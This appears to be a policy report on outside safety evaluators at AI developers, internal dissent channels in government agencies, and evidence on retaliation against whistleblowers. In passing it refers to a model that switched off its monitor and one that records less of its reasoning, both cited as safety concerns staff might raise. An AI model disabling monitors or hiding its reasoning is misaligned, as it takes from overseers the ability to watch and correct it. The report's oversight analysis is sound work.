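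OpenAI's first experiment gave outsiders less access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied the researchers on site and that their OpenAI laptops never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact the summary and not to disclose the redactions independently.

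On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet people it has not selected.

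Under this arrangement, an employee who wants to tell Apollo something her managers would dislike must let the company know before she can say much. Few people will do that weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). There is a good reason for this restriction, since employees can be mistaken. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim, so the company cannot suppress it entirely.

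Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But in a considerable improvement on July, Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report.

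Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessors but concludes, correctly, that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. OpenAI says no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The terms of the next round, which Transluce expects in early 2027, will therefore be a better test of OpenAI's intentions.

### How auditors and nuclear inspectors deal with staff

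Financial auditors have had access to companies for much longer than safety evaluators have. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, an auditor can require any employee to provide information, so an accounts clerk knows she may talk to the auditor. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a materially misleading answer commits a crime. American law focuses on company leaders, and SEC rules forbid directors, officers and those acting under their direction to mislead or coerce an auditor. An auditor who finds serious illegality must report it to the board, and if the board does nothing, the SEC must be told.

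These rules protect the audit better than they protect the clerk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency, Congress, or someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate. It is debatable whether an outside auditor fits the last description.

Resident nuclear inspectors are a closer match for evaluators who work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Plants must give them office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is roughly what Anthropic has offered METR. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Workers may speak privately with inspectors about conditions they think have caused a violation or needless exposure to radiation. The law forbids plants to punish people for taking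 safety concerns to the NRC, and employment agreements may not discourage this.

The NRC's inspectors manage this without giving away reactor secrets, but they have two advantages over METR. They work for the government, so telling them something is already a report to a regulator, and the plant cannot refuse to have them back. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners have the same two advantages. A federal statute also protects bank staff who give examiners information about possible violations of law, while no equivalent protects an Anthropic engineer who talks to METR.

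Even resident inspectors depend on what staff are willing to tell them. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors, but boric acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid by the time workers found it in 2002. The operator later paid $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Rules that would remove the guesswork

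Each company should give its staff a short list of what they may not tell an evaluator, and allow everything else. The security objection is that staff will misjudge borderline cases. A broad exclusion such as "architecture" can also hide the danger itself. Both problems shrink if the list forbids disclosing methods but allows descriptions of what a model does. An engineer could then say that a new model writes down much less of its reasoning than the last one, without explaining how the new model works. A competitor would still find that useful, but METR is not a competitor and has promised confidentiality.

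Conversations with evaluators should take place in person or on a company-run system, never on personal phones. If OpenAI and its researchers had followed this rule, there would be a complete record of what Korbak told Greenblatt and no need to search anyone's phone. A store of sensitive conversations would attract spies, so the company would have to guard it as closely as its research and delete old messages on a schedule. Staff will also worry that managers are reading their messages. The company could address this by requiring the board's safety committee to approve each search.

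Any employee should also be able to see an evaluator alone without telling her manager. Security staff will object most strongly to this, because a private conversation is a good way to pass on a secret. Meeting in a company room without phones or laptops would keep documents from leaving, but the evaluator would still remember what was said. Companies fear that evaluators will later join rivals, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods among its protocols. The remaining risk seems tolerable, because six vetted evaluators add very little to the risk companies already bear. Thousands of employees know such secrets, and California lets nearly all of them leave for a competitor at any time.

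People will make mistakes under any rules. OpenAI says that it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. It could promise in writing not to fire anyone who tells an evaluator something on the excluded list, provided it was an honest mistake and they reported it promptly. Because a spy would also claim to have made an honest mistake, the promise should not cover disclosures of model weights, passwords or attack methods, or anyone who repeats the mistake after a warning.

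Before dismissing an employee who works with evaluators, the company should tell her in writing what she disclosed and which rule it broke, and have someone outside her management chain review the case. Because the review might take weeks and the company cannot leave a suspected leaker with access to its systems for that long, it can suspend her access the same day and keep paying her. If the full reasons would expose a confidential source, the reviewer could see them and the employee could get a summary.

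A company can break its own rules, so California's legislature should add evaluators to SB 53's list of protected recipients. Companies would object that any group could then call itself an evaluator and lawfully receive leaks. The legislature could meet that objection by protecting only reports to evaluators that the company has given access and that have agreed to keep its secrets. The harder problem is that a developer could then avoid the new duty by giving no evaluator access. The change would therefore work best where the law also requires developers to have an evaluator. Illinois's new law requires annual independent audits, so the change would be easier to try there.

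## Internal channels for dissent in government, industry and AI companies

Outside evaluators hear only some of the concerns of a developer's staff, and an engineer who can get a serious answer from her own employer has less need to go to them. American government agencies have run formal channels for internal dissent since the early 1970s. Four of the best known handle diplomats' objections to foreign policy, nuclear regulators' disputes over technical findings, NASA engineers' arguments about whether to fly, and pilots' reports of mistakes. The AI companies' channels are much newer and lack several features that the older ones gained after failures.

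### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In April 1970, 20 American diplomats signed a letter to the Secretary of State condemning President Nixon's decision to invade Cambodia. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) describes a middle-of-the-night phone call demanding that a senior official fire them at once. The department kept them, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty", but nobody had to act on the statements. After staff objected, the department made the Secretary's Policy Planning Staff, a kind of in-house think tank, responsible for them in April 1972, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel* by AFSA, the diplomats' union.

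Under the State Department's *2 FAM 070 Dissent Channel* (1998), any employee who is a US citizen may send a dissent message, and the department must give it "serious, high-level review and response". The message must concern foreign policy, so a complaint about a transfer does not qualify. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), no supervisor, including an ambassador, may stop or alter the message, and the director of policy planning has 30 to 60 days to give a substantive reply. Employees give their names, which the department is supposed to share only with a small group of senior officials. The department's rules forbid reprisals.

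The public record shows only a small number of messages from diplomats each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”*. Several of the best known have leaked. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government. Their message reached the press within days, and President Obama did not change course. In 2017, about 1,000 signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "either get with the program or they can go". The watchdog group POGO quotes his remark at the start of *Stifling Dissent* (2020), its report on federal dissent channels.

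In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. The Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said he had read the warning and replied. Kabul fell about a month later. The channel worked as designed, since the warning reached Blinken in time, but it guarantees only a reply.

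Leaked messages from the State Department's Dissent Channel are a biased sample, because a message that improved a visa rule would probably stay secret. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reports that consular affairs and relations with individual countries were the most common subjects in the 1990s, and that recent dissents have led to new policies. Outsiders can seldom check such claims. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the Nixon administration misled the public by presenting the channel as a way for ordinary diplomats to gain influence. An AI developer could likewise get credit for a dissent channel that has no effect on its decisions.

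A diplomat who dissents has less legal protection than one who reports a crime, because federal whistleblower law generally excludes disagreement with lawful policy decisions. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) asked Congress to protect policy dissent too. An engineer who thinks her company accepts too much risk is often in the same position, because she is objecting to a lawful judgement.

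### Differing Professional Opinions at the nuclear regulator

Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have two formal ways to disagree with the agency. They can file a non-concurrence while a document is still a draft, or a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) once the agency has taken a position. NRC (2015) opens the DPO programme to employees and contractors and defines a DPO as "a conscientious expression of a judgment or position" that differs from the agency's. The filer does not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

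A small panel, usually including someone the filer proposed, studies the evidence and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The filer can appeal to a higher official and ask the agency to publish the file when the case closes. Filers normally give their names, and agency rules forbid retaliation. The NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1997), an earlier version of those rules, also promised recognition to filers who contributed significantly to the agency's mission.

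NRC staff formally contest about 10 or fewer of the agency's thousands of decisions a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Some of these objections have been at least partly right. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), about an illegal shipment from a nuclear plant in Washington state, the panel said it could not understand why the agency had accepted part of the operator's review.

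The main weakness has been delay. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona that lost one of its two emergency generators in an explosion. Its licence let it run for 10 days without the generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the agency agreed, and staff filed DPOs against the approvals. At the time the agency aimed to decide a DPO within 135 business days, about six months, and sometimes missed that target. Even a successful DPO would probably have been decided after the extra 62 days were over.

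In March 2026 the agency cut its target for answering an objection to between 11 and 21 business days. Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety. In two trials on non-concurrences, the agency took 7.5 business days on average. Filers will benefit from a quick answer, but the agency now judges an objection's importance before anyone has studied it closely.

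The NRC Office of the Inspector General, which is outside the management chain, audited the programme in 2000 (*Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*), and the NRC later rewrote its rules partly to carry out the auditors' recommendations.

### NASA after the loss of Columbia

When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. The shuttle broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts.

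The board's report explains why the requests for pictures failed. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the assessment, sent his request through the engineering department instead of the managers running the flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that someone wanted pictures but could not find a formal requirement for them, and NASA called off its request to the military. Foam had hit earlier shuttles that came home safely, so managers already believed it was harmless. The pictures could have shown that the wing was in danger, but the engineers had to show that first to get them. Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but he never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

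The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA now has three such authorities, for engineering, safety and health. A project manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement needs the agreement of someone whose budget the project does not control.

NASA also has a formal dissent procedure. An engineer who loses an argument can support the decision anyway or ask for a higher ruling. If she asks for a ruling, she and the manager write down the facts they agree on, their two positions and their reasons, and present them together to the next level up. The dispute can go as far as the Administrator, who runs the agency. There is little public information about how often engineers use the procedure.

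The best-known test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, though one safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. He did know what his engineers had advised, unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch.

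### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ridge and told their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976, though the FAA still pays for it.

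Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA. Its analysts may phone them with questions. The analysts then remove the names and add the report to a public database. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, far more than the other three schemes combined.

A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within 10 days. The FAA can still record the violation, and the immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

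NASA can alert the FAA to a hazard but cannot make the FAA act on it. Pilots had reported close encounters with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport for years before a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

### What the AI companies have published

OpenAI's Raising Concerns policy of January 2026 is open to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but the section on AI safety concerns has no deadlines. For these concerns, OpenAI says that its compliance team, with the help of experts, will check whether "the right decision makers" are acting on sufficient information. The team may then close the matter or send it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. Staff can report and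 receive replies anonymously.

This process would do little to help the engineer whose model switched off its monitor. Her manager had the authority to decide and had read her result, so the compliance team could reasonably close the case without asking whether the remaining safeguards were good enough. An NRC panel would have to examine that question.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading developer's and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also found no appeal process for staff who disagree with the outcome, no clear independence from executives, and no sign that the promises are legally binding. The policy does not mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them anyway.

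Anthropic's published procedure covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. AIWI notes that unpublished policies cover other misconduct, and that outside research partners also seem able to use the channel. Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, but can go to the board if they concern that officer. According to a change log that Anthropic (2023) keeps up to date, a revision in early 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

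Staff have nothing to report when a release complies with the policy, and the policies have become less demanding. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

The other developers publish less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Google's and Meta's codes of conduct described reporting channels and forbade retaliation. Meta's code referred to a whistleblower policy that the institute could not find. xAI had published no policy but said that staff could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

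Some companies described their unpublished rules in a survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google DeepMind reported the strongest deadlines, with an outcome within 90 days and a right to go to regulators if the company is late. xAI said its policy covered violations of law and set no deadlines. All four American and British companies that answered said their investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Outsiders cannot easily check these answers.

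The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on governance and accountability, a category that covers more than reporting channels. The highest grade was a B, and four companies received an F.

| Channel | Who may file | Who answers, and when | Who learns the filer's name | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent Channel | Employees who are US citizens | Director of policy planning, in 30 to 60 days | A small circle of senior officials | Department rules |
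| DPO | NRC employees and contractors | A senior manager, after a panel's review; target of 11 to 21 business days | The panel and managers | Agency rules |
| NASA formal dissent | Members of the project's team | The next level up, as far as the Administrator | Everyone involved | Agency rules and separately funded technical authorities |
| Aviation reporting | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | Nobody has to | NASA's analysts, who then remove it | Limited immunity from FAA penalties |
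| OpenAI, safety concerns | Employees, contractors and others working for it | Compliance team, no deadline | Nobody, if she reports anonymously | Company promise and any statute that applies |
| Anthropic, breaches of its scaling policy | Employees, directors and apparently some partners | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board | Nobody, if she reports anonymously | Company promise and any statute that applies |

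### What a company could copy

A developer could easily adopt the State Department's rule that a named official must give a substantive reply by a fixed date. It could also copy the NRC's panel, which includes one member the dissenter proposes. The NRC has nearly 3,000 staff and gets about 10 objections a year. At the same rate, a developer with 6,000 employees would get about 20, which is fewer than companies may fear.

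The companies' best reply is that a review may take too long, since a developer may have only days to decide on a release. OpenAI also argues that people with the full context can best settle safety disputes in the ordinary course of work. Most disputes should be settled that way. For the rest, the NRC's trials suggest that a small panel can finish in under two weeks. If the company cannot wait that long, it could release the model while the panel works, as long as it can still withdraw the model. It should wait for the panel before publishing a model's weights, because it could never recall them.

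Secrecy is a weaker objection. Diplomats' dissents are often classified, and the department still has to answer them. A panel of employees who already have access to the model would reveal nothing to competitors. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the whole file, but a company could publish how many dissents it received and how many changed a decision.

AI developers would find it harder to copy NASA's separation of technical approval from schedule and cost. A developer can keep a product manager from setting a safety lead's pay, but both may still answer to a chief executive who wants to release the product. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group under the company's original framework. NASA's Administrator can also overrule his engineers, but Congress can call him to explain the decision, and an inspector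 general can examine the records.

Company channels mostly lack that outside check. An objection to the chief executive's own decision may go no further than people he appointed, unless it reaches independent directors. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's October dismissals show the danger of relying on companies to supervise themselves. Anthropic has gone some way towards an outside check. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports. The trust could also audit how the company handles internal objections, much as the inspector general did at the NRC.

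The aviation scheme suits mistakes better than disagreements. An engineer who accidentally gave a test model access to the internet could report it without fear of punishment, and other developers could learn from her error. An independent operator would have to collect the reports, because companies are reluctant to disclose mistakes to competitors. Removing her name might not conceal her identity, since only a few people may have worked on the test. Her employer would also have to grant the immunity, because she has no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend.

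Procedures may fail where staff do not trust them. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the industry needs to change its culture as well as its rules. Rocha's unsent email supports his argument, since no rule stopped Rocha from sending it. But a company can change a procedure in a week, and if staff see a formal objection change a release, they have a reason to file the next one.

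## What happens to people who report, and whether reporting works

About 42,000 American federal employees answered a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears their appeals. The survey included questions about what would make them report wrongdoing. They cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about how it might treat them for making one, and more about saving lives than about any punishment or reward. An engineer deciding whether to object to a release presumably has similar priorities. There is good evidence about reporting on fraud, through hotlines and in government offices, but very little about reporting at AI companies.

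### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, discarded those that looked frivolous, and read news coverage of each remaining case, typically about 800 articles, to find out who first exposed it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press calls the Enron whistleblower.

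"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" analyzes 152 fraud cases, excluding those that a company's own managers or directors brought to light. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC about 7%. Some of the cases credited to journalists may have started with a secret tip from an employee, so the employees' true share could be higher.

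Employees learn about a fraud in the course of their work, while a regulator has to look for it. Money also seems to matter. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud on the federal government can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The whistleblowers in the sample who won such cases collected $46.7 million on average. It would be hard to offer an AI engineer a similar reward for reporting a dangerous but lawful release, because the government would recover no money to share.

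In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The paper's percentages imply only about 14 named employees, and the 82% figure counts allegations, not court findings.

The evidence on auditors is better because it includes a comparison group. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client the same year or soon after, compared with about 15% of auditors who did not expose their client's fraud. The first group had only about 16 auditors, but the gap is large. METR and Apollo Research are in a similar position, since a developer that dislikes their findings can choose not to invite them back.

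Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees who report fraud had any effect. Their sample ends in 2004, so the law had little time to work, and the finding is weak evidence against newer laws such as SB 53. Still, employees who could lose their careers by reporting may want more than a right to sue.

### Hotlines and later lawsuits

Most reports stay inside the company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems to over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The paper counted a system as more active if more employees used it, they gave more information, and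 managers followed up more often.

Companies with more active reporting systems had less legal trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements, according to a NAVEX Global summary (2018). If use follows a bell curve, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average company and one with more use than five-sixths of the others.

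Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpret a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. Executives often assume instead that many reports mean many problems. Compliance officers told the researchers that several leadership teams aimed for zero reports, which a company can achieve by not telling anyone about the hotline.

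Hotlines may prevent lawsuits, but the study cannot establish that they do. A well-run company may both encourage reports and treat people decently, so fewer of them have reason to sue. The company that supplied the data sells hotlines, although the study appeared in a leading accounting journal.

For AI developers, a bigger limitation is that the two million reports concern matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, where an investigator can usually find out whether someone broke a rule. Whoever receives the engineer's report about the failed monitor has to judge whether the remaining safeguards are good enough, and the data give little indication of how well a hotline handles that.

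### How often people suffer for reporting

Surveys of whole workforces include people whose reports never made the news. The MSPB has run several, and its 2011 report *Blowing the Whistle* compares its 2010 survey with one from 1992. Australia's Whistling While They Work project, under A. J. Brown of Griffith University, surveyed 7,663 public servants at 118 agencies and published the results in 2008. About a third of those it contacted replied. CFA Institute summarises a 2011 survey of American workers in general, in which 45% had observed wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it.

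| Study | Whose experience it counts | Share who said they suffered for it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% | Everyone whose report stayed private |
| MSPB, 2010 | Federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report | About a third, including threats | People who had left the government |
| Whistling While They Work | Public servants who reported when it was not part of their job | 22% | People who had left their agency |
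| US workforce survey, 2011 | Workers who reported wrongdoing | 22% | People who never reported because they feared the consequences |

All four figures depend on what people believed about their employer's motives, and some of those people were surely mistaken. The figures also vary greatly with the wording of the question and the country. BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* (2026) cites 46% from the 2023 Global Business Ethics Survey, about double the American figure for 2011.

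Selection alone could explain most of the gap between 22% and 82%. Suppose that 1,000 people report and 220 of them face retaliation. Those 220 have a grievance, and perhaps a lawsuit, so one in ten becomes publicly known. The other 780 mostly have no reason to call a journalist, and only one in 200 becomes known. The public then hears about 22 people who faced retaliation and about four who did not, and concludes that 85% of whistleblowers face retaliation.

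Selection can also make reporting look safer than it is. Dyck and colleagues note that people who chose to speak probably expected it to be worth what they would lose, so their losses understate what an average employee would face. The government surveys went only to current employees, so they missed anyone who had lost a job for reporting. The risk to an ordinary employee who reports something is therefore probably somewhat above 22% but well below what the famous cases suggest.

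The Australian figure doesn't fit a safety engineer exactly, because it leaves out people whose job was to report. Her employer expects bad news from her, which may make retaliation less likely. But the Australian researchers found that mistreatment was more common when the wrongdoer outranked the person reporting, and an engineer who objects to a release is usually objecting to a senior person's decision.

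The MSPB's figure was also about a third in 1992. Congress strengthened the whistleblower law in 1994, but court decisions such as *Huffman* then narrowed it, so the lack of change is weak evidence about what a well-drafted law can do. The survey also predates the 2012 reform.

### Software engineers and AI ethics staff before the boom

Two studies from 2023 examined technology workers in more depth through interviews. They help explain why people hold back, but neither can be used to estimate how often this happens.

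*It's About Power*, by Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb, surveyed 115 people who worked in software and interviewed 21, across five continents. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Many easily recognised ethical problems but could not get anyone to fix them. Their companies' incentives worked against fixing the problems, and some of them depended on their jobs for income or the right to stay in the country. The researchers concluded that ethics training does little good if engineers lack the power to act on it, and that engineers would have more power if they acted together.

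This conflicts with a common view of technology workers. The 2021 essay *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* describes them as "a scarce and valuable asset" who therefore "wield power". That was an assertion, and the interviews suggest it is much truer of groups than of individuals. A company that is reluctant to lose a whole team may still ignore its members when they act alone.

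Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 technology workers about the job of getting AI ethics into products. These workers described three obstacles:

- their companies organised work around product launches, so ethical questions looked like a cause of delay;
- managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure;
- frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the workers relied on to get anything done.

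Without an established process, they had to raise problems in their own name and rely on personal goodwill. The researchers found that this put them at considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

Both studies relied on volunteers, who may have been unusually frustrated, and most participants did not work at companies like OpenAI or Anthropic. Safety testing at those companies has since become more formal, partly because SB 53 requires a published framework, so the first two obstacles may be smaller now. The third persists, and AIWI, the support group for AI insiders, notes that OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in under two years.

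### What AI company staff have told surveys

AIWI anonymously surveyed staff at the leading developers in 2025. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Of respondents at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% did not know that it existed or where to find it. Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something they saw was a serious risk.

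The comments also expressed distrust. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one respondent who expected using official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out who had taken the whistleblowing training. If that is accurate, the company was discouraging people from even learning the rules.

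These results are plausible but rough. Koch did not say how many people responded, and AIWI recruited them partly through its own network, which probably has a higher share of worried people than the average team. AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it benefits from a result showing that nobody can find them. The awareness figures may already be out of date, because SB 53 now requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights.

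*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more recent survey by Movchan Agency. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

The survey question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", though headlines presented the result as silence about safety. An employee who once let a colleague exaggerate in a product demonstration would count. "AI workers" may also include many people who have never seen an unreleased frontier model. The number therefore does not measure silence about catastrophic risk. *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (Outten & Golden, 2026) found that one-third of American workers fear consequences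 for reporting misconduct, but the two figures should not be compared, because the surveys asked about different things and Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents employees.

Reporters have found staff who do voice their concerns. In the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a dozen employees described colleagues organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of them said that some staff were pressing top executives for a pause. After Jacob Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Perhaps many staff talk freely to each other and to friendly managers but hesitate to put an objection on record or take it outside, though a dozen people who agreed to talk to a journalist cannot establish that either.

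Better figures may come from a second survey, which AIWI designed with Coventry University for staff at six developers. It checks whether respondents work there by asking about details only insiders would know. AIWI tells respondents that it collects no metadata, but also says that, to catch impostors, it examines metadata on how they complete the survey. Such surveys are difficult because stricter checks on whether respondents are insiders will make them feel less anonymous.

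Some companies have not made such research easier. One served AIWI with a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at its employees, AIWI told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

### Whether the known AI cases achieved anything

AIWI has also collected more than 70 whistleblowing cases from AI and technology companies and published 22 of them, naming the whistleblower in six. AIWI says all six brought about some change at the company. Three have since founded organisations, and one, Shane Jones, still works at Microsoft, where he raised his concerns. Lukasz Krupski won two legal cases against Tesla and received about £10,000, but he remains unemployed.

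The claim that every case had an impact is weaker than it sounds. AIWI counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and any case that reaches the newspapers will produce that. It did not ask the companies for their side. It credits Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement with influencing SB 53, but says the direct link is unknown. Reports that changed nothing probably never became well known enough to be included in the collection.

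Anonymous disclosure has become more common. In AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, 16 of 30 selected disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026 concerned AI safety, more than all the named cases in the collection, which go back to 2018. These disclosures went through journalists, and they may be less anonymous than the sources hoped. According to AIWI's summary of press reports, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked stories with internal messages to identify employees who had seen the information.

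Public records are a poor guide to how much retaliation occurs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no new publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation case at OpenAI between its summer 2025 edition and November 2025. Staff may have had nothing to report, or they may have reported concerns quietly and either kept their jobs or lost them and signed a settlement.

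### What follows for AI developers

An engineer at an AI developer who raises a concern internally, without accusing a particular person or leaking anything, will most likely keep her job. This is inferred from other workforces, where most people who reported concerns said they had not suffered for it. Nobody has measured how often AI developers retaliate. The belief that they usually do rests on a handful of disputed dismissals, and there is no better evidence that they usually don't.

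Being hard to replace probably protects leading researchers, but the evidence is mostly journalists' interviews and a few reversals under staff pressure, and we can infer little from it about contractors or new graduates. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4, says OpenAI removed him from the programme after he took his concerns to the board.

Retaliation costs employees more when they hold unvested equity. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested equity and sees a 22% chance of losing it if she reports. Her expected loss is $440,000. If a civil servant earning $100,000 a year faces the same chance of losing six months' pay, his expected loss is $11,000, a fortieth as much. The engineer is richer and can probably find work sooner, so she does not suffer 40 times as much. But she may stay silent at a level of risk that the civil servant would accept, so the same rate of retaliation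 could silence more people at an AI developer than in a government office.

Reporting is even riskier for employees on work visas. An engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Widder and colleagues' interviews support the idea that depending on a visa keeps people quiet. It is reasonable to guess that this happens at AI developers, but the effect there has not been measured.

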